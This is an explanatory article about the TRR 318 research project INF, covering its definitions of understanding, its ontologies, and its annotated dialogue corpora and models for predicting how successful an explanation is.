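# The TRR 318 project on assessing explanation quality (Project INF)

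## What the project was asked to do

Project INF, "Toward a framework for assessing explanation quality", was a computer science project that ran from July 2021 to December 2025. Its researchers studied how to tell whether an explanation has worked. INF was one of twenty projects in TRR 318 "Constructing Explainability", a research centre that the German Research Foundation (DFG) funds at the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld. TRR stands for Transregio, the DFG's label for a research centre that several universities share.

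The centre works on explainable AI (XAI), research on making the behaviour and decisions of AI systems understandable to people. A typical XAI program takes a decision, such as a refused loan, and lists the factors that influenced it most. The founders of TRR 318 rejected an assumption behind much of this research, that each decision has one ideal explanation which the program only has to find and present. Their abstract for the DFG's *TRR 318* objects that a system which merely provides information may miss what the person already understands and what they need to know.

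### Explaining as joint work

In the terms used by the centre's researchers, an explainer explains something, the explanandum, to an explainee, who is meant to understand it. In XAI the explainer is usually a machine. The researchers propose that the two co-construct the explanation, which means they shape it together, turn by turn, and settle along the way what exactly needs explaining, instead of the explainer handing over a finished explanation. The idea comes from a 2021 article by Katharina Rohlfing, a psycholinguist at Paderborn and the centre's spokesperson, and her colleagues. According to *Mama Always Had a Way of Explaining Things So I Could Understand* (Wachsmuth and Alshomary, 2022), they reasoned that explanations can in general succeed only if the two sides co-construct them.

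Heike Buhl, a psychologist at the centre, gives an everyday example in TRR 318's brochure *Constructing Explainability* (2025). A guest in a dark hallway asks how to turn on the light and is told "Press the switch", which is all the guest needs. If the guest then asks how the switch works, the same answer is useless, and a good one has to mention the lever that closes a connection and lets the current flow. A grader who saw only "Press the switch" could not tell whether it deserved full marks or none without knowing what the guest wanted and what the guest could do afterwards. The second question also came up only once the guest had the first answer, so the explanandum changed during the conversation.

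Such a conversation relies on monitoring, which means tracking what the explainee has understood so far, and scaffolding, which means adjusting the next step to that understanding. Fichtel, Spliethöver, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2025) studied language models as explainers in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*. In their account, the explainer does both, asking questions that reveal gaps in the explainee's knowledge and then giving more or less help accordingly. In the centre's wider usage, the explainee also monitors and scaffolds, for instance by signalling that the level of detail is wrong.

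Rohlfing and colleagues also stated the idea semi-formally. At moment *t* the explainee has some understanding of the explanandum, *C*(*t*). The explainer cannot observe *C*(*t*) directly, so she builds a model of it, *M*(*t*), from signs such as questions, nods or a puzzled face. She also has a goal, *G*(*t*), for what the explainee should understand, which may shift as the two talk. Monitoring means comparing *M*(*t*) with *G*(*t*), and scaffolding is whatever she does next to narrow the gap. Anyone who judges the explanation from a transcript is in much the same position as the explainer, because they too must infer *C*(*t*) from signs they can misread.

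Read literally, the claim that only co-constructed explanations succeed is too strong, since people learn from manuals and recipes every day. When the DFG extended the centre's funding, Rohlfing said more cautiously that an explanation in the form of a monologue "may not be successful" (Paderborn University, *Major success for Paderborn and Bielefeld research into social artificial intelligence*, 2025). According to the same press release, the centre has shown that explanations are effective only if they take the receiver's perspective into account. This claim is weaker still, because a well-written leaflet can do that without any dialogue. If co-construction were part of the definition of success, no study could find a successful explanation without it. INF therefore needed a measure of success that did not include dialogue in order to test whether dialogue helps.

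### The centre and INF's place in it

The DFG announced the centre in May 2021, with about 14 million euros in funding for four years, according to Paderborn University's *Jointly developing explanations*. The first phase had 22 project leaders, from disciplines including computer science, linguistics, philosophy and economics. Sixteen of the twenty projects fell into three areas. Area A's six projects dealt with the interaction itself; A02, for example, was about monitoring the understanding of explanations. Area B's four projects treated explaining as a social practice, with attention to roles, institutions and ethics. In one area B study, researchers followed how police departments in German-speaking regions pass on machine predictions of burglary risk. Area C's six projects were about representing and computing explanations, with topics ranging from machine learning to metaphors as a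 tool for explaining.

INF spanned all three. The centre's brochure lists it among the "intersecting projects", beside those for public outreach, graduate training and administration, and describes it in one line as providing "an overarching research infrastructure". That description covers half of the job but omits the framework for assessing quality named in the project's title.

Philipp Cimiano and Henning Wachsmuth led INF. Cimiano is professor of computer science at Bielefeld, works on knowledge representation and language processing, and is the centre's deputy spokesperson. Wachsmuth works at the university in Hannover, which became a partner in the project through him. TRR 318's *Projekt INF* lists Meisam Booshehri and Maximilian Spliethöver as research staff. Booshehri is first author of most of the project's papers on definitions. Student assistants in all three cities supported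 the researchers.

Other parts of TRR 318 also studied understanding. About twenty researchers from across the centre formed a separate group to work out what understanding is, and in 2023 the centre held a conference on measuring it. When Cimiano speaks in the brochure of "new instruments to measure whether someone understood something", he is speaking for TRR 318 as a whole, so INF deserves credit for such an instrument only if its own members built it.

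### Services for the other projects

Project INF's first promise was a glossary. Cimiano says the biggest challenge of the first phase was bringing the disciplines together, and that the researchers had to develop a shared language before anything else. Josephine Fisher, a doctoral researcher in linguistics, adds that different disciplines sometimes use the same terms in completely different ways.

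INF's second promise was guidelines for collecting and annotating data. Annotating means attaching labels to stretches of recorded or transcribed talk. Fisher's account shows why projects wanted the guidelines. When her team gathered its data, the psychologists needed an extra questionnaire and the computational linguists needed the material in a different structure. With common rules, the projects' data could "flow directly into analyses of what is a successful explanation", according to Paderborn University's *TRR 318* description of INF.

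The third service was help with turning context variables into data. The police study illustrates this, though nothing indicates that INF worked on it. The study found that how people request and give explanations depends partly on how formal the setting is. To compare police offices with, say, a children's hospital, someone has to decide what values "formality" can take and how an annotator or a program should recognise them.

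INF delivered the glossary as a website, the INF Wiki. Most of it is a catalogue of explanation moves, which are the functions a turn can serve in an explanation, such as checking a point or signalling an emotion. INF grouped the moves by whether the explainer, the explainee or either can make them, and added examples from real dialogues or the literature so that the entries could also serve as annotation guidelines. The wiki also lists cognitive biases and reasoning strategies.

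In September 2022 INF tried out the catalogue by asking members of the centre to label the last five turns of a conversation in which a physicist discusses extra dimensions of space with a string theorist (INF Wiki, *A Collaborative Annotation Task for Activity Afternoon Sept 28th, 2022*). One of those turns, "Hmm. Okay, that's nice.", could express agreement, politeness or doubt. The explainer seems to have been unsure as well, because he next asks whether the idea sounds plausible. INF told annotators to be as exhaustive as possible and allowed several labels for the same fragment. This is a sensible way to find out which labels people tend to use, but it makes agreement between annotators hard to judge, since two different lists of labels can both be right.

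The catalogue stayed provisional. The editors noted in a hidden comment in the source text of the INF Wiki main page that some of the categories were "rough estimates" and might change after a closer look at data. The latest edit, in January 2025, replaced a web address and did not change the comment.

The basic terms were not quite settled either. INF Wiki's *Other terms* defines the explainer as "the agent who steers an explanation forward", a definition the project took from the centre's funding proposal. The 2025 brochure defines the explainer as the one "responsible for delivering an explanation", which is close to the view the founders had set out to replace. An explainee who asks a series of good questions may well fit the first definition but not the second, since they steer the explanation without delivering any of it. Sorting moves by role in a catalogue requires knowing which of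 the two people is the explainer.

### Research on quality

The remaining promises were about new knowledge. According to TRR 318's *Project INF*, the computer scientists would first analyse explanations in natural language, such as written records from other projects or dialogues from internet forums, and then develop criteria and tools that researchers could apply to explanations. Forum threads are plentiful, but nobody tests whether the person who asked the question understood the answer, so analysts have to rely on a thank-you or a follow-up question.

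L3S's *Towards a Framework for Assessing Explanation Quality*, from the Hannover research centre where Wachsmuth is based, has the most ambitious version of the plan. It takes success to be the explainee's reaching the intended form of understanding, and it asks what successful explaining processes have in common everywhere and what depends on the setting. The work was to go in steps:

1. Define a common vocabulary for the elements of an explaining process.
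2. Find out which dimensions of quality one can assess.
3. Build and evaluate computational methods that analyse the content, style and structure of explanations, using linguistic features, aspects of the interaction and whatever is known of the context.
4. Establish a "first theory of explanation quality" on the basis of the vocabulary, and support it with evidence.

Each step depends on the ones before it, and the first is also the glossary that INF had to provide for its colleagues. The service and the research were therefore never fully separate, since an unsettled definition in the wiki was also a problem for the theory. The services could still be useful without the theory, because a shared set of labels helps two projects compare their data even if no one ever shows which labels are associated with understanding.

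Some partners promised more than others. Paderborn University describes a conceptual framework that would yield insights into the criteria for success and critical reflections on them, which is much less than a theory with empirical support. None of the partners promised a single score for explanations, so it would be unfair to fault INF for not producing one, but INF did undertake to supply the dimensions, criteria and tools.

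The length of INF's publication list is a poor measure of how much the project worked on explanation quality. TRR 318's German page for the project lists fifteen titles. Three are about generating morally framed arguments, generating counter-arguments, and producing short snippets for argument search. Two more are about detecting social bias in language and distinguishing it from dialect. INF's members wrote these five papers, and some of the methods may have carried over, but the papers do not address whether an explanation is good. The other ten include definitions, a dialogue corpus, a system architecture and two book chapters. Only one of the ten has "quality" in its title, and one other has "success".

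### What became of INF

In November 2025 the DFG approved a second phase for the centre, with about 14 million euros for three and a half years from January 2026. INF kept its short name and got a new task, "Retrieval-augmented information provision", which is to run until June 2029. Its principal investigators are Rohlfing and Axel-Cyrille Ngonga Ngomo, a computer scientist at Paderborn.

The new INF is to build an infrastructure that holds the centre's research products, links them to external open data and answers questions about them, according to *TRR 318 INF* by Ngonga Ngomo's research group, DICE. It is to answer the questions using retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection for relevant passages and a language model then writes an answer from them.

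INF has kept only the service half of its old mandate. According to Paderborn University's *TRR 318-2* description, it still looks after data for all projects, now with more emphasis on making data and software open to people outside the centre. The description still mentions "cross-cutting research questions" but doesn't name any. It lists assessing the quality of explanations only as a focus of the first phase, along with modelling dialogue sequences and developing ontologies (formal systems of definitions) and tools. The new tasks include neither the criteria nor the theory. Other projects now address whether people understand, including the new C07, which is about adapting language models to build explanations with their users and has Wachsmuth as one of its leaders.

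The change has left some records confusing. The DFG now lists INF as *Retrieval-augmented information provision (INF)* with a term "since 2021", although that title dates from 2026. L3S gives 30 June 2025 as the end of the old project, while Paderborn University gives December 2025. The later date is correct, because the DFG names Cimiano and Wachsmuth as heads until December 2025. June was probably the original plan, as four years from July 2021 end there, but the centre's first phase lasted four and a half years.

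## Definitions of explanation, understanding and success

INF judges an explanation by its success, meaning whether the explainee reaches the intended understanding. The same explanation can therefore succeed with one person and fail with another. For example, "Press the switch" is enough for a guest who wants light, but not for one who wants to know how the switch works.

Outside TRR 318, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods*, also treat success as depending on both what the explanation contains and what the explainee understands. In *Measuring Understanding* (2023), a call for conference papers, TRR 318 writes that "if an explanation is successful, it results in an understanding", and describes measuring understanding as an open methodological problem.

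It is less clear whose intention counts. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) says in one place that the aim depends on the explainer's goal and in another that it varies with the explainee's goals. TRR 318's public glossary, *Sprache für die Beschreibung von Erklärprozessen*, ties understanding to what is important for the user. A bank may want a rejected loan applicant to accept the refusal, while she wants to know how to contest it. In a co-constructed explanation, the two sides may also agree on a new aim halfway through. An assessor therefore has to record which aim counts and when the two sides agreed on it. Otherwise, the aim could shift to whatever the explainee ended up understanding, and no explanation could fail.

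Success is also not quite the same as quality. Buschmeier and colleagues allow that an explanation, however good, may produce no understanding or only a false impression of it. For example, a tired listener can miss the point of a clear explanation.

### Comprehension and enabledness

Buschmeier and colleagues' paper, revised in October 2025, is the centre's fullest account of what "understanding" means. Its twenty authors come from across TRR 318 but include none of INF's first-phase leaders or research staff, so it is the wider centre's work rather than INF's.

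The authors distinguish two forms of understanding. Comprehension is "knowing that", which covers facts and concepts a person can put into words. Enabledness is "knowing how", the ability to do or decide something. INF's glossary in INF Wiki already had a version of this distinction, taken from the centre's funding proposal, but it uses "enabling" for explanations that help someone choose or act. The later term, "enabledness", describes the explainee's state, which a test can try to measure.

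Comprehension and enabledness both range from shallow to deep. The paper illustrates this with a short computer program that prints the song "99 Bottles", lowering a counter by one after each verse until it reaches zero. Someone with shallow comprehension knows that the program prints the song and that certain lines repeat while the counter is above zero. Someone with deep comprehension also sees that lowering the counter eventually stops the repetition, and may notice that the program will print "1 bottles". Shallow enabledness is enough to make the song start at 77, while fixing "1 bottles" takes deep enabledness. The paper sets no fixed threshold for "deep", because it depends on the subject and on what the person wants to achieve. A high degree of both comprehension and enabledness gives a person what the paper calls agency, the capacity to control a situation flexibly in pursuit of their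 own goals.

The board game *Quarto!* illustrates how one of the two forms can occur without the other. It has sixteen pieces, each tall or short, light or dark, square or round, and solid or hollow. Players take turns placing a piece on a four-by-four board, and the first to complete a line of four pieces that share a property wins. Each player chooses the piece the opponent must place next.

After having the game explained to her, a player called Anna might be able to recite every rule and say why choosing the opponent's piece is risky. Then, with three tall pieces in a row and the fourth square free, she hands over a tall piece because she was only checking the colours. She has comprehension but little enabledness. Ben, who picked up the game by playing with his sister, never makes this mistake, but he can't say why he avoids the tall piece. Anna would get full marks on a questionnaire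 about the rules and strategy, while Ben might fail it. If they were shown a picture of the board and asked which piece to hand over, Ben would pass and Anna would fail.

*Bridging the Dual Nature* (Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of test, measuring comprehension with 25 agree-or-disagree statements and enabledness with six pictured game situations, each with three to eight possible answers. Guessing would get about half of the statements right but at most a third of the situations. Trained assistants explained the game to students, stressing either its rules and pieces, its strategy, or the connection between the two. Students who heard the connected version scored higher on enabledness than the other students taken together, but not on comprehension.

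That result fits the idea that the two forms are distinct, but it is fragile. Answers to the six enabledness questions were poorly correlated with one another, with an internal consistency of 0.49, when researchers usually want at least 0.7. The difference also stopped being statistically significant when the researchers put back two participants they had excluded for inattention.

### How the two forms depend on each other

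Buschmeier and colleagues expect comprehension and enabledness to support each other. A novice who changes a line of code and watches what happens learns what the line means, and knowing more about the language makes the next change easier. But the two may not improve together. As a skill becomes automatic, it gets harder to put into words, so comprehension may decline while enabledness improves. Comprehension can also exceed enabledness, as when students learn things at school that they can't apply. Buschmeier and colleagues give the example of a person who knows a great deal about spinning wheels and fibres but not how fast to draw out the fibre or how to stop the wheel.

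The authors maintain that deep enabledness requires deep comprehension, and that the extreme case of one without the other does not occur in real life. This is hard to reconcile with their own example of deep enabledness with shallow comprehension, native speakers of English, who use "I am reading" and "I read" correctly but often cannot explain the choice. Either native speakers are an exception to the rule, or they comprehend more than they can say, in which case people cannot always put their comprehension into words. The authors discuss such implicit knowledge, but their definition leaves little room for it.

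Measuring comprehension poses a related difficulty, because it can be observed only when a person does something, such as summarising or answering a question. The researchers accept that these abilities are themselves forms of enabledness, so comprehension cannot be tested on its own. At the centre's November 2023 conference, the cognitive scientist Niels Taatgen described an arithmetic test that measured something other than its labels suggested. According to TRR 318's conference page, *Measuring Understanding*, the publisher had designed the test to cover topics such as weight, length and clock time, but data from 2,480 students showed that they differed instead in general skills, including reading and multi-step reasoning. A questionnaire about *Quarto!* could easily measure reading skill too.

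Asking people whether they understood does not solve this problem, since they may be mistaken. Buschmeier and colleagues suspect that people misjudge their comprehension more often than their enabledness. This is plausible, because Anna would discover a mistake about her ability to play as soon as she lost a game, whereas a wrong belief about why a rule exists might never affect her play. For skills that have become automatic, they suggest combining a task with a questionnaire. If someone succeeded at the task but could not explain how or why, that would suggest shallow comprehension.

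### The ontologies

INF's own work on definitions was more formal. Meisam Booshehri and Philipp Cimiano of INF, together with the linguist Hendrik Buschmeier, set out to build an ontology, which classifies the things in a field and the relations between them. An ontology can include logical rules that a program uses to draw conclusions. Projects that sort their data into the same categories can also combine and compare their results.

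The three researchers built on Basic Formal Ontology (BFO), an international standard set of very general categories that specialised ontologies can share. BFO divides everything into continuants, which persist through time, and occurrents, which happen. A light switch is a continuant because all of it is there at any moment, while a conversation is an occurrent because its parts follow one another.

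Booshehri, Buschmeier and Cimiano, in *Towards a BFO-based Ontology of Understanding in Explanatory Interactions*, a workshop paper from October 2024, classify an explanation as a process and therefore as an occurrent. Earlier ontologies for XAI had treated it as an object or as the output of a program. The authors reserve the word "explanans" for the side of an explanation that persists. Applied to the board game, their categories look like this:

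| Term | BFO side | In the *Quarto!* case |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer and explainee | Continuant | The two people at the table |
| Explanans | Continuant | The account of the rules, as a product |
| Explanation | Occurrent | The conversation in which one person explains the game |
| Understanding | Occurrent | The explainee's working out of why the choice of piece matters |
| Understanding display | Occurrent, part of the explanation | A nod, or "So I choose yours?" |

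The explanandum can seemingly be either something that persists, such as the rules of a game, or something that happens, such as the refusal of a loan, because INF's glossary defines it broadly enough to include both entities and events. The group analyses the term in *A BFO-based ontological analysis of entities in Social XAI* (Booshehri, Buschmeier and Cimiano, 2025), along with explanans, explanation, understanding, explainer, explainee and context. They also try to reconcile the view that two people jointly construct the explanandum with the view that each constructs their own. This matters for assessment because two people may both leave satisfied even if they have different ideas of what they are discussing.

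Treating understanding as a process lets the authors follow several aspects of it over time. In the 2024 paper they borrow six from Bloom's taxonomy, a well-known list of learning objectives: knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. They sketch the growth of each with the formula

*y* = 0.5 + (log(*t* + 2) / log *m*) × (1 + 0.1 sin(*n*π*t*/10)),

where *t* is time and *y* is the level reached. A larger *m* makes growth slower, and *n* sets how often the curve wobbles. For knowledge, *m* is 2 and *n* is 0, so the level rises from 1.5 at the start to about 4.1 after ten units of time. For evaluation, *m* is 13 and *n* is 10, and the level rises only from about 0.8 to 1.5. The authors say that the formula is an illustration and not a precise model. They did not fit it to data, and the levels have no unit, so the curves cannot tell anyone how fast people come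 to understand things.

"Comprehension" also has a narrower meaning here than in the paper by Buschmeier, who is an author of both papers, and colleagues. There it is one of two forms of understanding and can be very deep. A project using both papers would first have to decide how Bloom's six levels correspond to comprehension and enabledness.

### What an observer can see

The ontology distinguishes understanding from understanding displays. Understanding is a private mental process, while displays are signs that other people can see or hear, such as nods, glances, "mhm" or a relevant question. Booshehri and colleagues count displays as part of the explanation because they help steer what the explainer does next. An observer has to infer the understanding itself from these displays.

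Judging understanding from what people say or do can overestimate or underestimate it. A nod may mean "I understand" or just "go on", as Paderborn University points out in its description of A02, the centre's project on monitoring understanding. Buschmeier and colleagues cite research on dental students, whose supervisors rely more on how students move than on what they say. A student may claim to understand a procedure and then lean over the patient in a way that shows otherwise. In other research they cite, learners could neither solve a mathematical problem nor explain their attempt, but their gestures conveyed information relevant to the correct solution.

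Buschmeier and colleagues conclude that an AI explainer has to distinguish claims of understanding, such as "I see", from demonstrations of it, such as choosing the right piece, and weight them differently. They list an architecture for co-constructive systems, proposed by Booshehri and others in 2024, among the ways to model monitoring and scaffolding in a program. Such a program has to keep updating *M*(*t*), the explainer's model of what the user has understood.

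### Vocabulary or criteria

The ontologies supply vocabulary, but none of the seven terms in the 2025 paper is "success" or "quality". The nearest category in the 2024 paper is "understanding achievement", the instant at which the process of understanding culminates, but the paper's examples include "Huh?" moments as well as "Aha" moments. Realising that one is lost can be progress, though it is hardly the intended understanding. To say which of two explanations was better, someone who had described both completely in BFO terms would still need a stated aim, a test and a standard for passing it.

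This does not count against building the ontology, since L3S's plan for INF put a common vocabulary first and a theory of quality later. But a vocabulary is worth the effort mainly if other people use it, and there is little sign that they do. INF and A02 jointly funded the 2024 paper and also produced a conference abstract, *A BFO-based ontology of context for Social XAI* (Booshehri, Buschmeier and Cimiano, 2025). No other project is known to have organised its data with the ontology. Comprehension and enabledness have been used somewhat more, because Terfloth and colleagues built a questionnaire around them, but four of that study's six authors also helped write the original definitions.

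### What counts as an explanation

At the 2023 conference, a more basic challenge also came from researchers in conversation analysis, who study recordings of talk to see how the participants themselves make sense of it. Albert, Buschmeier and colleagues (2023), in *What "counts" as explanation in social interaction?*, argue that explaining is something people do with each other. A technical model that ignores this may offer the same solution in every context and fail to give users what they would consider a proper explanation. *What counts as explanation in social interaction?*, a notice from Horizon, a research institute in Nottingham, adds that the group wanted to encourage critical reflection on the technical idea of explanation and was not looking for a general metric of explainability.

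The definitions partly answer this challenge. In the ontology, an explanation is a process with participants, so a leaflet is an explanans, not an explanation. With these definitions, a researcher also knows to look for displays of understanding throughout the conversation, not only at the end. But the definitions aren't enough to determine whether the people in a particular conversation treated a remark as an explanation, which requires looking at what they did next.

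Conversation analysts may also doubt that there is a hidden understanding. Sylvaine Tuncer of King's College London, a keynote speaker at the conference, proposed treating understanding and explanation as "continuous, collaborative accomplishments". This approach suits studying how people reach agreement in conversation, but it is less suitable for judging success, because Anna and her explainer might agree that she had understood and both be wrong. INF's definition requires that Anna's understanding can differ from what the two of them displayed, and a test after the conversation is one way to check what she understood.

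The conversation analysts' question is harder to ignore when the explainer is a machine. Klowait et al. (2024) observed people using an AI simulation alongside a GPT-4-based chatbot meant to explain the simulation. The chatbot worked as an explainer only when people actively engaged with it as a partner in the explanation. A researcher who graded only the chatbot's text might have given credit for explanations that nobody had treated as explanations.

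## Annotated dialogues and the prediction of their quality

INF's researchers compiled two collections, or corpora, of written dialogues to study how explanations unfold. One comes from a video series in which experts explain science, the other from a Reddit forum where anyone can answer. Annotators labelled the turns in both corpora but rated the success of the explanations only in the Reddit dialogues.

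### Experts on video

Wachsmuth and Alshomary published the first corpus in 2022 with *Mama Always Had a Way of Explaining Things So I Could Understand*. It consists of 65 transcripts from *5 Levels*, a series by the magazine *Wired*. In each video an expert explains one topic, such as blockchain or black holes, to a child, a teenager, an undergraduate, a graduate student and finally a fellow expert. The corpus covers 13 topics and 1,550 turns, a little over five hours of talk. Five freelance annotators gave every turn three labels, and the researchers later used the same labels for Reddit:

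| Kind of label | Options | Agreement, *Wired* | Agreement, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic relation | Main topic, subtopic, related topic, no or other topic | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Dialogue act | Check question, what/how question, other question; confirming, disconfirming or other answer; agreeing, disagreeing or informing statement; other | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Explanation move | Test understanding, test prior knowledge, provide explanation, request explanation, signal understanding, signal non-understanding, provide feedback, provide assessment, provide extra information, other | 0.43 | 0.73 |

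A dialogue act is the general function of a turn, and one act can serve several explanation moves. For example, the experts on *5 Levels* used check questions mostly to find out what the other person already knew, but also to test whether that person had understood an explanation or to ask for one.

The agreement figures are values of Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. The *Wired* values are moderate, which Wachsmuth and Alshomary note is in line with other subjective labelling tasks. They combined the five annotators' labels for each turn into one, using a program that gives more weight to the more reliable annotators.

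The annotators had to choose the single best label of each kind for a whole turn, and an expert's turn is 44 words long on average. If an expert explains gravity for six sentences and ends with "Does that make sense?", the best label is probably "provide explanation", and the check at the end goes unlabeled. The corpus may therefore contain more checks of understanding than the 56 the annotators marked.

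The labels show that experts adapt to the explainee. Related topics take up 8.4% of turns with children and 30.9% with colleagues, so the experts seem to keep children on the main subject. Check questions are rarer with more knowledgeable explainees, while informing statements rise from 34.0% to 52.9% of turns. The explainees also explain things themselves, in 270 of their 760 turns.

None of this shows which explanations were good, because the corpus has no quality scores. INF's researchers later called these conversations successful, but nobody had tested the explainees or rated the dialogues. A magazine also has good reason to publish conversations that go well.

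Booshehri, Buschmeier and colleagues relabelled the *Wired* dialogues with a larger inventory of moves in *Modeling Explanations as Processes* (2024). They then described each speaker by a vector with one number per move. Explainers who ask and tell in similar proportions get similar vectors, and the researchers discuss using an explainee's vector to predict whether that person is, say, a child or a colleague. This could help an AI explainer work out whom it is talking to, which is part of monitoring. But explainees have their level of expertise before the conversation starts, so predicting it does not measure what the explanation achieved.

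### Strangers on Reddit

For evidence on whether explanations succeed, INF used the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people ask for simple explanations. In *Modeling the Quality of Dialogical Explanations*, Alshomary, Lange and colleagues (2024) collected the 100 most-commented threads from each month between 2019 and 2021. They treated the person who started a thread as the explainee and the writers of popular replies as explainers. They kept only exchanges in which the two took at least six turns, which left 399 dialogues on 204 questions, averaging 8.7 turns.

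Three annotators labelled the turns and scored each dialogue from 1 (the explanation failed completely and no understanding was visible) to 5 (the explanation was fully satisfactory and understanding was clearly visible). About a quarter of the dialogues got a 1 and about a quarter got a 5. Agreement on the scores was 0.61 by Krippendorff's alpha, which treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 as milder than one between 1 and 5. This is a little below the 0.67 that researchers often want before they draw even tentative conclusions.

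Disagreeing statements make up 13% of the turns on Reddit and under 1% in the *Wired* videos. Explainers on Reddit also rarely test prior knowledge (0.5% of all turns, against 7.2% in the videos) or understanding (0.5%, against 3.6%). Some of these differences must come from the setting, since a physicist sitting opposite a child can hardly start without finding out what the child knows, and guests on a video have little reason to argue with their host.

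The scores have several weaknesses as a measure of explanatory success. Alshomary and colleagues concede that the annotators had to guess what the explainee understood, and that these guesses are not always right. Explainees show few signs of understanding on a forum, where no one can see them nod or look puzzled. Many people presumably read an answer, understand it and close the page. The scale's wording places an explainee who understood but showed no sign of it near the bottom, with those who understood nothing.

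The scale also combines understanding with satisfaction. Someone who asks why airlines sell more tickets than they have seats may understand the answer perfectly and still be angry. Annotators could reasonably score that dialogue low for the anger or high for the understanding. Conversely, a simple but wrong answer can leave a person fully satisfied.

The six-turn minimum excludes the quickest successes, such as a question, a clear answer and a "thanks, got it", which take only three turns. Choosing the threads with the most comments probably also favours contentious questions. The corpus therefore consists of explanations that needed or provoked a long discussion, and its share of failures does not show how often explanations fail in everyday life.

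### Which turns go with failure

The clearest pattern in the Reddit data is that disagreement is concentrated in dialogues with low scores. Of the 450 disagreeing statements, 59% are in dialogues with a score of 1 and only 2% in dialogues with a score of 5. Dialogues with a score of 1 contain about 29% of all turns, so disagreement is about twice as common there as it would be if it were unrelated to the score. By contrast, 17% of agreeing statements are in dialogues with a score of 1 and 35% in dialogues with a score of 5.

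The 108 turns in which explainees signal that they don't understand are also mostly from bad dialogues, with 53% from dialogues that received a score of 1. This correlation is partly built into the method, because the same annotators labelled the turns and scored the dialogues, and the scale instructed them to look for visible understanding. Someone who has just marked a turn as "signal non-understanding" will naturally give the dialogue a low score.

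Checking is also linked to low scores, which is more surprising, but the evidence is thin. Only 17 turns in the whole corpus test understanding. Nine of them (53%) are in dialogues with a score of 1, compared with about five if checks had nothing to do with the score. The difference is four turns, some of which may even be from the same conversation. The evidence on testing prior knowledge is just as thin, with ten of 17 turns in dialogues with a score of 1.

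Even if the pattern is real, Alshomary and colleagues suggest that explainers may use these moves only after they have failed to give a good explanation, so checking need not do damage. The one-label rule could add to the effect, because a friendly "does that help?" at the end of a long answer gets labelled "provide explanation", while an exasperated "do you even know what inflation is?" is more likely to be a separate turn with its own label. It would help to know whether the checks came before or after the first sign of trouble.

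The same caution applies to disagreement, despite the larger numbers. Disagreement may make an explanation worse, or a bad explanation may cause disagreement. A touchy subject could also cause both. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to change what explainers do, for instance by asking half of them to check understanding early on, and then test the explainees.

Alshomary and colleagues also looked at sequences of dialogue acts. The most frequent sequence, three rounds of a question followed by information, occurs in 14 dialogues, 12 of which scored 4 or 5. Six dialogues with a fourth round all scored 2 or 3. They conclude that longer interactions indicate lower quality. This is plausible, since people who have understood tend to stop asking, but six dialogues are very little evidence.

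### A model of the factors

Booshehri, Buschmeier and Cimiano (2024) extended the correlation analysis in *A model of factors contributing to the success of dialogical explanations*. They annotated 362 dialogues from the same forum by hand, again using an existing set of explanation moves and a five-point scale of success. They then computed how strongly each move correlates with success and qualitatively examined the moves whose correlations were significant. The result is a conceptual model of the main factors that contribute to a successful explanatory dialogue.

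This is probably the closest INF came to the "first theory of explanation quality" in its plans. The conceptual model goes beyond a list of correlations by describing how the factors fit together. But "contribute" is a causal word, and the evidence is correlational. The researchers also derived the model from the dialogues they had annotated, so its agreement with those dialogues is not a test of it. A proper test would need new conversations, preferably from somewhere other than Reddit, because an AI explainer that talks to a loan applicant, for example, is unlikely to meet the same mixture of curiosity and argument.

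Both Reddit studies depend on outsiders' impressions of written exchanges from one forum, so they do not confirm each other as two independent experiments would. If the outsiders overlook people who understood without saying so, that error affects both studies.

### Predicting the score

Alshomary and colleagues also tried to predict the scores automatically with two language models that can process long texts, the Longformer and a hierarchical attention transformer. Both are small and old by current standards, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers put a marker in front of each turn for the speaker's role, explainer or explainee. In some versions they added markers for the turn's dialogue act, explanation move or topic relation, or for all three. The model took the dialogue as one sequence of markers and text and output a score.

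The researchers trained the models on dialogues about 154 questions and tested them on dialogues about the other 50, so that no model could profit from having seen the same question before. They measured the root mean squared error (RMSE). To calculate it, one squares the difference between the predicted and the actual score for each dialogue, averages the squares and takes the square root, which makes large misses count more than small ones. Lower is better:

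| Input to the model | Hierarchical transformer | Longformer |
|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the average score) | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Text alone | 1.42 | 1.34 |
| Text and dialogue acts from annotators | 1.29 | 1.31 |
| Text and all three labels from annotators | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Text and all three labels from a program | 1.28 | 1.34 |

The text alone already improves the predictions, and adding dialogue acts improves those of the hierarchical transformer noticeably further. The Longformer, which predicted better from the text alone, gains little from them. The labels may therefore mostly have supplied information that a stronger model can extract from the text. If so, turn labels would improve the predictions of today's much stronger models even less, though they would still be useful to people who want to know why a dialogue got its score.

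The best result, 1.28, surprisingly came with labels assigned by a program whose F1-score was only about 0.4 out of 1 on the Reddit dialogues for each kind of label. This score falls when a program misses a label or assigns one wrongly, and it gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. But 93% of the turns have one of three moves: providing an explanation, requesting one or giving feedback. A program that handles these well can be useful even if it hardly ever recognises a test of understanding. The difference between 1.28 and 1.30 is also too small to mean anything with a test set of 729 turns, or roughly 80 dialogues.

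The best versions had a mean absolute error of 1.05, so their predictions were off by about one point on average. Always guessing the average rating gives an error of 1.42, so the models reduced the error by about a quarter. That may be accurate enough to pick out the worst conversations in a large collection, but it is far too imprecise for deciding which of two decent explanations is better.

Alshomary and colleagues hoped that a program could also warn explainers early enough to change course. They gave the hierarchical transformer only the first 10% of each dialogue, then 20%, and so on. The error shrank as the input grew, and by 70% the versions with dialogue acts or all labels already did well. In a dialogue of average length, 70% is about six turns, which leaves two or three. In practice, however, a program following a live conversation has no way to determine when 70% of it is over.

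Fichtel and colleagues later retrained the labelling program on both corpora for *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, with comparable accuracy. They used it to label the turns of language models that were explaining things to people. Their counts of how often the models tested understanding therefore come from a program trained on very few examples of that move, at least from Reddit.

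A newer language model would very likely predict the scores more accurately, but it would learn to predict the opinion of three annotators. If they mistook an explainee's politeness for understanding, a more accurate model would reproduce that mistake more closely.

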